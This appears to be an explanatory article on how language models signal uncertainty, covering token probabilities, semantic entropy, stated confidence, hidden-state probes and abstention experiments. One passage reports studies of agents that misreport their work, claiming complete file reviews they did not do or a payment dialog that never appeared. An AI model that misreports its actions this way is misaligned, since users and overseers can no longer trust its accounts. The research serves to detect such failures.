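# How a language model should handle claims it internally flags as unsupported

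## What it means for a model to flag its own claim

Some claims in a language model's answers are based on something it learned or read and others have no basis, but the prose usually sounds the same. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how often models hedge without prompting, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

A model flags a claim when a confidence signal for that claim falls below a threshold that people have chosen. A claim here is one checkable assertion, such as a date or a place of birth. Researchers derive confidence signals from several signs that a claim may be unsupported. The model may have given the word it wrote a low probability, or it may answer differently on a second try. It may report low confidence when someone asks for a number, or its internal values may resemble those that usually accompany wrong answers. The model can still write a flagged claim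 without acting on the flag.

### How a model writes a sentence

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one token, either the likeliest or a weighted random draw, and the cycle starts again. In the notation of Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

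p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a model writes this invented sentence about an obscure figure, "The architect was born in Lyon in 1912." It gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.95 but "1912" only 0.40, with 1911, 1921 and a dozen other years sharing the rest. (Real models often split a year into several tokens, which changes the arithmetic but not the point.) The model writes 1912 because no other year has a higher probability. The finished sentence states both claims in the same way, so a reader cannot tell that the model gave the year a much lower probability than the city.

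To turn the text into those probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. The hidden state is the vector of numbers it computes at one token after one layer. For example, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) reads the hidden state at the last token of an answer, before anyone asks the model whether the answer is right. Users never see these numbers, but anyone with the model's weights can record them, so most of this research uses open models.

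The model's core training objective is to predict the next word, not to guarantee truth, as *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, points out. Biographies nearly always give a year at that point in the sentence, so the model writes one even when it has not learned which year is right and has to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

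Kalai and colleagues explain why models often get birthdays wrong. No pattern connects a person to a date, so a model can only memorise it, and many such facts appear once or never in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model (one fresh from its first round of training) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound applies to models that always give some plausible answer, in proportion to what they learned. It would not apply to a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know". Later training could in principle move models towards that behaviour, but most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score. The problem is worst for rare subjects, so an obscure architect's birth year is a typical case. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on concepts that do not exist, describes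 this pattern as well established.

### Unsupported is not the same as false

Such errors are usually called "hallucinations". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term's meaning shifted from text with no basis in a source document to text that is wrong about the world. An unsupported claim is one supported by neither the model's learned knowledge nor the sources it was given. It may still be true, as when a model guesses that an architect was born in 1912 and happens to be right. A supported claim can also be false, for example if every biography in the training data repeats the same mistake.

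In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a supplied document gives Google's founding year as 2001, but the model answers 1998, which is correct. Huang (2026) shows in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that whether contradicting a document counts as a failure depends on the task. In Huang's example, a passage names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful to the passage, while giving the current holder may be factually correct. If the user asked who held the office according to the document, the older name is the correct reply.

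Support can be missing in three places, and the means of checking differ.

The first is learned knowledge, as with the architect's year. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) calls output inconsistent with the training data "extrinsic" hallucination. Nobody can look up what a model absorbed from trillions of words, so researchers use stand-ins. Agnimo and colleagues treat Wikipedia as a proxy for what a model should know, and test whether it declines to answer questions about made-up entities. Internal signals matter most here because there is no document to check against.

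The second possible source of support is a document supplied to the model, such as a contract the user pasted in or a page from a search. A person or a second program can compare the claim with the text. HalluLens calls a mismatch between them an "intrinsic" hallucination, though other authors draw the line between "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently.

The third is the record of the model's own actions. Many models now work as agents that run commands, open files and click through websites, then report what they did. "I ran the tests" has support if the log contains a test run. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button on a booking site and reported a "Payment has been completed" dialog that did not appear in the tool's output.

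Agents' reports often contain unsupported claims. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave file-review jobs to twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B, and compared each final report with the log. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Qwen3.8-27B made the explicit claim most often, in 73.7% of its incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made it least often, in 9.8%, but failed to mention the gap in another 65.9%. In ordinary coding work, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. They add that a gap in the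 record does not prove a claim false. An agent that writes "the tests pass" without running them may still be right.

These rates count unsupported claims, but a comparison with logs cannot show how many of them a confidence signal would have flagged. In principle, this kind of claim needs no confidence signal, because the log is already available.

### What can be done with a flagged claim

Suppose the signal for "1912" falls below the threshold and the signal for "Lyon" does not. The possible outcomes look like this:

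| Response | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| Retraction | "The architect was born in Lyon in 1912. On reflection, I have no good grounds for that year." |
| Correction | "The architect was born in Lyon in 1912. That year is wrong: it was 1921." |
| Verification | The model searches for a civil register or a biography, then gives the year it finds there. |
| Uncertainty label | "The architect was born in Lyon, possibly in 1912." |
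| Abstention | "The architect was born in Lyon." |
| No action | "The architect was born in Lyon in 1912." |

A model retracts a claim when it explicitly acknowledges that something it already said is wrong or unsupported. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, count this as a retraction whether or not a right answer follows. A correction is a retraction that also supplies a replacement, which may be as unsupported as the original claim. A model abstains when it declines to answer or leaves the claim out, so the reader never sees the claim, even if it was right. An uncertainty label (words, a number or a visual mark) keeps the claim and shows the reader how sure the model is of it.

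Verification is the only response that brings in new evidence. The other responses use what the model already holds, and asking the same model again adds nothing new. Repeated answers can expose disagreement, but as Huang notes, their agreement "supplies no independent witness".

All of this assumes that the flag attaches to the year and not to the whole sentence, since withdrawing the sentence would also remove Lyon. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flags individual claims in this way for the model Gemma-3-12B-IT. The system marks each span that makes a checkable claim, scores each span separately, and prompts the model to maintain, retract or correct each low-scoring one. Maintaining a claim leaves the text unchanged, just as taking no action would, but the model has reconsidered the claim first.

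### Four signals, and how to judge them

Four kinds of signal recur throughout the research:

- Token probability is the probability that the model gave to the text it actually wrote, here 0.40 for "1912".
- Agreement across repeated answers is the share of fresh attempts that give the same meaning, for instance four in ten naming 1912 while all ten name Lyon.
- Stated confidence is what the model reports, in words or numbers, when asked how sure it is.
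- A probe score comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property such as correctness from hidden states.

None of these signals directly measures whether a claim is supported. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 ways of computing uncertainty on Mistral-7B and two Llama-2 models (7B and 13B), and found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely by task and was often weak. So a signal needs testing before anyone relies on it, and there are two different things to test.

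Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy over many claims. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of ten claims and eight are true, it is calibrated at that level. If only five are true, it is overconfident. Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups claims with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a perfect score is zero.

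Discrimination is a signal's ability to rank true claims above false ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random true claim scores above a random false one. Suppose three true claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true claim scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

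A well-calibrated confidence signal can still fail to separate true claims from false ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that gives 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its true and false claims all get the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold flags either everything or nothing. A model that gave 30% to every true claim and 20% to every false one would be badly calibrated, but flagging claims scored below 25% would catch exactly the false ones. Poor calibration is much easier to fix because rescaling can correct the scores afterwards, whereas no rescaling that preserves their order can improve a bad ranking.

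Some real models behave much like the 60% model. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared signals from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After rescaling, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement across ten repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), because it stayed near the models' average accuracy. In nine of ten combinations of model and dataset it never rose above 50%, and it separated right answers from wrong ones about half as well as agreement did. Unprompted hedging is also a weak signal of error. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, for an AUROC of 0.56.

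For realistic factual questions, Yona and colleagues find that AUROC values in the literature cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. This is far better than chance, but any threshold still produces a substantial number of false alarms and misses.

### What "the model knows" might mean

When a model flags a claim, the phrase "the model knows the claim is unsupported" could describe several facts about the model's internal state, and these do not always occur together.

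In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured four signals on the same conversations. One of them, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked to judge its own answer. "Likelihood" is token probability averaged over the answer. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B on 195 trivia questions. The first set is for its initial answer, and the second is for its reply after the user objected and proposed a plausible but wrong answer.

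| Signal | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.73 |
| Likelihood | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 → 0.26 | 0.85 → 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.85 → 0.86 |

One message from the user made likelihood a mediocre signal instead of a good one, improved the ranking by stated confidence, and barely changed P(True). Tran concludes that the four signals cannot all be estimates of a single underlying confidence. The exact pattern is specific to Qwen2.5-7B, but the signals also disagreed with one another on four other models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

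Some of that disagreement may be noise. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as a verbal category, and as a choice between answering and passing. The results hardly correlated, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.25. A signal that changes this much with the format of the question is probably a poor measure of confidence, so its disagreement with the other signals is weak evidence of a second belief.

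Noise does not explain everything. Lu distinguished whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct when asked, which normally go together. In one illustration, a model gives 197 for 14 × 14 and then endorses the answer with a probability of 0.86. Lu examined cases where the two differed in four models of up to 14 billion parameters. Directions in the hidden states that contrast correct with incorrect answers often gave higher scores to wrong answers the model endorsed than to right answers it rejected. A probe trained to find truth may therefore be detecting whether the model endorses an answer.

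Yona and colleagues want models to express faithful uncertainty, meaning that a model's wording should convey as much confidence in a claim as the model has internally, whether or not the claim is true. They define internal confidence by how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. If it were defined by the probe instead, the honest sentence about the architect might be different. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a stricter standard from Herrmann and Levinstein, which requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use in the model's behaviour before attributing a belief to it, so a single verbal report is not enough.

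Whether a claim counts as flagged also depends on when the model is tested. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that the models themselves contradicted when asked about the same facts separately. For instance, a model would name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. Probes applied to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B just after the answer poorly distinguished these errors from correct answers. Similarly, a model could write that the architect was born in 1912 while a probe classified its hidden state as belief, yet answer 1921 when asked only for the year.

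## What token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated confidence measure

Researchers can collect three of the four signals without access to a model's hidden states. Token probabilities are available with the text if the company running the model releases them. Anyone who can question the model can collect repeated answers and stated confidence, and for many commercial models these are the only signals outsiders can get. Missing support is only one of several possible causes of a low score on any of the three.

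### Token probability

A model already computes token probabilities when it generates text, so using them as a signal requires no extra computation. The probability of a single token, such as 0.40 for "1912", is easy to interpret.

Scoring a whole answer is harder. Multiplying the token probabilities penalises length, so a twenty-token sentence with a probability of 0.9 for each token scores only 0.12. Researchers often average the log-probabilities instead, which brings that sentence back to 0.9 per token. But averaging can hide a weak claim. If nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the token for the year has 0.40, the average comes to about 0.95.

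Wording causes a bigger problem. Suppose a model always gives the year as 1912, but writes "In 1912" 40% of the time, "He was born in 1912" 35% and "The year was 1912" 25%. Its most likely answer has a probability of 0.40, the same as "1912" got from the model that spread its probability over different years, even though this model never varies the year.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this because the answer is a single digit. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) used them to test Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, which all answered without reasoning first. The questions were short factual ones from SimpleQA, converted to four options each, and ten-option exam questions from MMLU-Pro.

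The raw probabilities were far too high, so Kumaran rescaled them. The method, called temperature scaling, divides each option's log-probability ℓ by a constant T and turns the results back into probabilities that sum to one:

confidence = exp(ℓ_chosen / T) / Σ exp(ℓ_i / T)

Researchers pick T on a separate set of questions to match confidence to accuracy as closely as possible. T was 4.1 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. If GPT-4o gave one option 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, rescaling would lower the 0.97 to about 0.50. After rescaling, calibration errors were about 0.07 or less, and AUROC ranged from 0.62 (Gemma 3 on SimpleQA) to 0.80 (Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro).

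Even under these conditions, the signal measures only how likely the model rates one listed option relative to the others, because the probabilities sum to one even if the list doesn't contain the right answer.

Token probability works less well for models that reason at length before answering. By the time such a model writes its final answer, it has usually settled on one in its reasoning, so that answer gets a probability near 1 whether it is right or wrong. Kumaran tried cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and reading the option probabilities there. This gave an AUROC of 0.69 on SimpleQA and 0.74 on MMLU-Pro for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.56 and 0.54 for Qwen3 235B in its reasoning mode. On SuperGPQA, a harder exam set, the models had often not settled on an option by that point, and the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. Two other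 reasoning models, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B, did not provide suitable probabilities.

### Semantic entropy

Asking the same question several times avoids the wording problem if the answers are grouped by meaning. Semantic entropy is the best-known measure of this kind. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use random sampling to generate ten answers to a question. A second model groups two answers together if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

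In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the share p_k of each group is the number of answers in it divided by the total, and

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. Suppose six of ten answers say 1912, three say 1914 and one says 1921:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats

The model with three ways of writing 1912 would score zero, because all its answers fall into one group. Entropy computed over its exact wordings would be 1.08, higher than the score of the model that varies the year.

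| Ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All the same year | 0 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 |
| Five and five | 0.69 |
| Six, three and one | 0.90 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |

Entropy is related to agreement but does not always rank answers the same way. Ten samples split five-five have lower entropy than ten split six-three-one, even though the most common answer has a smaller share.

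When token probabilities are available, a fuller version of the measure weights each answer by its probability instead of counting it once. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well, so the measure can also be used when only a model's text is available.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers across five question sets and six chat models: Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B), Falcon (7B and 40B) and Mistral 7B. An entropy that ignores meaning scored 0.69. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, scored 0.70, and a classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.69.

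For longer text, the method needs an extra stage. Farquhar and colleagues took 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. They had a model turn each claim into questions, such as "When was the architect born?", and sampled three new answers to each question. Regenerating a sentence would not have worked, because one attempt may describe the person's family and the next their career. Averaging the entropy over the questions detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

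Semantic entropy describes the question rather than any particular answer, so the score would still be 0.90 if the model had shown the user 1921, the one-in-ten answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the measure to single claims by sampling 25 responses and labelling each as implying the claim, contradicting it or neither. The score is the entropy over those three labels, so it would be zero if all 25 responses contradicted the claim, just as it would if all 25 implied it. A system that flags claims this way also needs to check whether the responses imply or contradict the claim.

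The grouping can also go wrong, and dates are a typical case. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. A year does not imply a particular day, so the answers went into separate groups and the model scored as uncertain. Grouping also adds computation. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. It proposes an estimate based on Bayesian statistics that takes less computation.

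The most serious limit of entropy is that it cannot detect an error that a model has learned from its training data and repeats every time. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so any threshold that flags them flags every answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random draw. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one.

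A model can also repeat an unsupported guess. If it always picks the most likely token, it will write 1912 ten times out of ten, even if 1912 has a probability of only 0.40. Repeated sampling therefore requires drawing tokens at random.

### Stated confidence

Researchers ask a model to state its confidence either along with the question or afterwards, when they show the model its answer. The reply may be a number from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100, or a phrase from a list running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In every format, the model generates the reply as text, one token at a time, and nothing in that process forces the stated confidence to match the probabilities the model assigned to its answer.

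In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence models stated in their answers with the probability they assigned to those answers. The study covered 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, nearly all with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, ranging from grammar to general knowledge, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.135, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

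Averaging makes the two measures appear to match better than they do. When Zhang and colleagues compared mean scores for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48, largely because instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions, as chatbots do) score higher on both measures than base models. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was almost exactly zero. Those models were also worse calibrated, with an average calibration error for stated confidence of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for base models.

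Part of the explanation is that models use so little of the scale. If a model answers 8, 9 or 10 to nearly everything, its ratings can hardly separate a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.9. Between the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with 14 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the ratings fell from 1.23 points to 0.71. The average correlation for each generation also fell, from 0.34 to 0.22. However, Zhang and colleagues found that more widely spread ratings ranked answers better but were further from the token probabilities.

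Ratings also changed with text that had no bearing on the answer. The researchers put a short passage of criticism, praise or nonsense before the questions for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Text added to the prompt | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism of earlier answers | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise for earlier answers | 8.81 | 0.13 |
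| Irrelevant remarks | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report the model's own probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Even criticism made the models report slightly more confidence. The ratings shifted only slightly, but the correlation fell by a third to a half. Asking the models to report their own probabilities had no statistically reliable effect on either figure.

For free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic entropy over five samples. They reversed the sign of the correlation, so a positive value means the model states more confidence when its sampled answers agree in meaning. For instruction-tuned models in the Llama and Mistral families, correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from −0.02 to 0.25 on CoQA, where the questions form a conversation about a passage. Base models usually had lower correlations on both.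 These figures could understate the link, because the prompts attached random confidence scores to the example answers, which may have added noise.

Stated confidence still carries some usable information. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence, rated from 0 to 10, raised this to 78.3%. They recommend testing the ratings on questions of the same kind before using them to filter answers. Where token probabilities are available, they also suggest flagging answers that have a high rating but a low probability.

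### Whether confidence decides if a model answers

Researchers read these signals from outside, but a model might also use something like them itself when it chooses between answering and abstaining. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this in a four-phase experiment, published as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026). Their analysis covered GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

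The experiment used 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each. For the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the options were the winner, a similar wrong name, a less similar one (Linus Pauling) and an absurd one (Golden Gate). The experiment used a separate 1,000 questions to calibrate the token probabilities.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. Rescaled token probabilities gave a confidence score for each answer before abstaining was an option. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

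The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain, and a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, more often when its confidence in the first phase had been lower. From this, Kumaran and colleagues inferred a threshold of about 77%, the confidence at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Abstention declines gradually as confidence rises past the threshold. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o still abstains about 27% of the time when its confidence is 20 points above the threshold.

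Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as the question's difficulty, its topic and how much relevant text a Wikipedia search returned. But confidence alone still predicted abstention far from perfectly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. Accuracy on the questions GPT-4o still answered rose only to 69.1%. Compared with the first phase, GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones.

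The third phase tested whether confidence causally affects abstention by steering Gemma 3 27B. The researchers took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and measured how far the probability of its best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining. They averaged the hidden states separately for 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one, and used the difference between the averages as a "high-confidence" vector. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. Adding the vector at full strength cut the rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

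In a mediation analysis, about 67% of this effect came from redistributed confidence, meaning that probability moved from the abstain option to the real answers. Another 26% came from a change in the decision rule, which made Gemma more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence.

The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, and the analysis measured redistributed confidence as the change in the gap between the best real answer and the abstain option. That change and the gap's starting value together determine whether Gemma abstains, so the change would almost inevitably account for much of the effect. The steering vector came from the same gap. The experiment shows that a direction in Gemma's hidden states controls abstention, but that direction could represent either confidence in the facts or a tendency to pick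 the fifth option. The second phase avoids this problem because its confidence scores came from questions with no abstain option.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated level, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Abstention rose with the level, but the models did not apply it literally. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was 80% and the stated level was about 46%. Gemma rarely abstained with the original instruction, so the researchers tested 20 rewordings. Most worked much better, and the researchers used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% level. A developer who writes "abstain if you are less than 70% sure" into a prompt therefore can't assume the model will use 70% as its cut-off.

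Kumaran and colleagues also collected stated confidence in the first phase. It was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models it still helped predict abstention after the researchers accounted for token probability.

### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

In the June 2026 study that also tested token probabilities, Kumaran proposes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. This would explain why stated confidence improves predictions of what the model does. It is not obvious why it would do so if it were simply a poor estimate of correctness.

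Each model first answered a question. In a separate call it saw the question and its answer and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale, with no mention of abstaining. Later it saw them again and had to choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each signal. One measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separates answers the model committed to from those it withheld. These are the results for SimpleQA:

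| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: commitment | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence was barely better than guessing at identifying correct answers, but much better at predicting whether the model would abstain. The median gap between these two scores, including MMLU-Pro, was 0.13. For token probability it was about 0.02, although Gemma 3 and GPT-4o had sizeable gaps on SimpleQA. The pattern held when Kumaran removed a cautionary passage from the prompt, even though this cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%.

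In four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B in reasoning mode), stated confidence also predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. The finding that token probability follows correctness is secure only for the models that answered without reasoning, because token probability is such a poor signal in the others.

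Stated confidence may be only an estimate of correctness, even if it predicts whether a model commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model estimates how likely its answer is to be correct and commits whenever the estimate exceeds 70%. The estimate will predict the decision almost perfectly, because it determines the decision, but it will predict correctness only as well as the model can judge it.

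Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing from stated confidence whatever token probability could account for. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran reasoned, the remainder would be noise and predict nothing. The remainder predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from token probability whatever stated confidence could account for, the remainder predicted both commitment (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

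This test does not rule out a simpler explanation, that the model's estimate of its chance of being right is itself wrong. The test assumes that errors enter only when the model reports its confidence, and so cannot affect its later decision. But if the model overestimates this chance, reports the overestimate and later acts on it, the remainder will predict the decision but not whether the model is right, as Kumaran found. A separate readiness to commit would produce the same results.

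Kumaran also cites cases where higher remainders went with wrong answers as further evidence against the simpler account. Those cases may be an artefact of repeated scores. If a model gives almost every answer the same rating, subtracting the part that token probability predicts leaves a remainder that ranks answers in nearly the reverse order of token probability. In the clearest example, from a version of the test that used a 0-to-100 scale, Gemma 4 rated more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers at 100. The remainder had an AUROC for correctness of 0.215, close to the 0.21 that would result from reversing token probability's ranking, which had an AUROC of 0.79.

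The test conditions may also have favoured the commitment result. The models rated their confidence and made their decision in similar settings, both times looking at a finished answer, whereas token probability was measured as they answered. P(True) would have been a useful comparison because it is a token probability measured after the model sees its answer. In Tran's trivia tests on Qwen2.5-7B, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, so looking back at an answer does not in itself lose the information about whether it is right.

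Steering gives the commitment reading some support. Kumaran built a steering vector from Gemma 4's hidden states just after the answer, keeping only the part specific to stated confidence. Steering with this vector changed how often the model abstained. But steering with the part specific to token probability did too, so both kinds of information seem to affect the decision.

A high stated confidence is better evidence of what a model will do than of whether it is right. If a model rates "1912" at nine out of ten, it will probably keep that year when asked whether to show it to a user, but the high rating makes the year only slightly more likely to be correct. Kumaran suggests that current training may reward confident or cautious behaviour without tying it to accuracy, and that training on confidence scores might change this.

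## What probes of the model's hidden states measure

Probe scores come from a model's hidden states instead of its output. Researchers have used them to decide when a model should search and to reward it during training. Both uses rely on a low score meaning that a claim is probably wrong, which depends on what the probe learned to detect.

### How to build a correctness probe

Suppose researchers want a score for claims such as "The architect was born in 1912." The usual procedure has five steps:

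1. Ask the model thousands of factual questions and save its answers.
2. Label each answer correct or incorrect, often by having a second model compare it with a reference.
3. Run each question and answer through the model and record the hidden state at one token, usually the last token of the answer, at every layer.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state, and pick the layer where it works best on questions kept out of the fitting.
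5. Test the finished probe on new questions, preferably from a different dataset.

The classifier is often a logistic regression. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, fits one at each layer, using one correct and one incorrect answer to every question. The regression multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

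The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and answers that lie further along it score higher. A simpler probe takes the average hidden state of the correct answers, subtracts the average for the incorrect ones, and uses the difference as w.

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, followed much the same steps with a more flexible classifier on Qwen3.5-9B. They trained it on three sets of questions that require combining several facts, then tested it on three sets of simpler questions that it had never seen. A larger Qwen model labelled the answers, and a human check agreed with 98 of 100 labels. These are the AUROCs when the model answered from memory:

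| Signal | Same datasets as training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten extra samples | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Hidden states alone | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Hidden states, token probabilities, attention and layer contributions | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The hidden states were still useful on unfamiliar datasets, though on TriviaQA repeated sampling did better than all the internal signals combined. Classifiers given only the text scored within a few points of the full detector on the familiar datasets but well below it on the hardest unfamiliar ones. A good result on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe uses anything beyond wording.

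A classifier's accuracy should also be compared with the score from giving every answer the same verdict. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters and predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy from the first token of the answer. But on the TriviaQA test questions, calling every Llama-3-8B answer correct would score 69.9%. A classifier on the model's hidden states scored 75.9%, and asking the model for its confidence after it answered scored 78.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, which was right less often, the hidden-state classifier had a clearer advantage, scoring 78.2% against 72.7% for asking the model and 56.7% for always giving the same verdict.

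### What a successful probe may have learned

A probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of answers in its training data, which may have little to do with truth. In one task from *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), an answer counted as correct if the identifier it gave existed in a fixed knowledge base. Predicting correctness from the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. Adding hidden states to the output-side signals raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, where there was more room to improve, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama.

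Question difficulty is another shortcut that a probe can use to predict correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used three categories of question with correctness rates of 62%, 33% and 20%, so a probe that recognised only the category would predict correctness fairly well. Predictions from hidden states improved on the best prediction from the prompt by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

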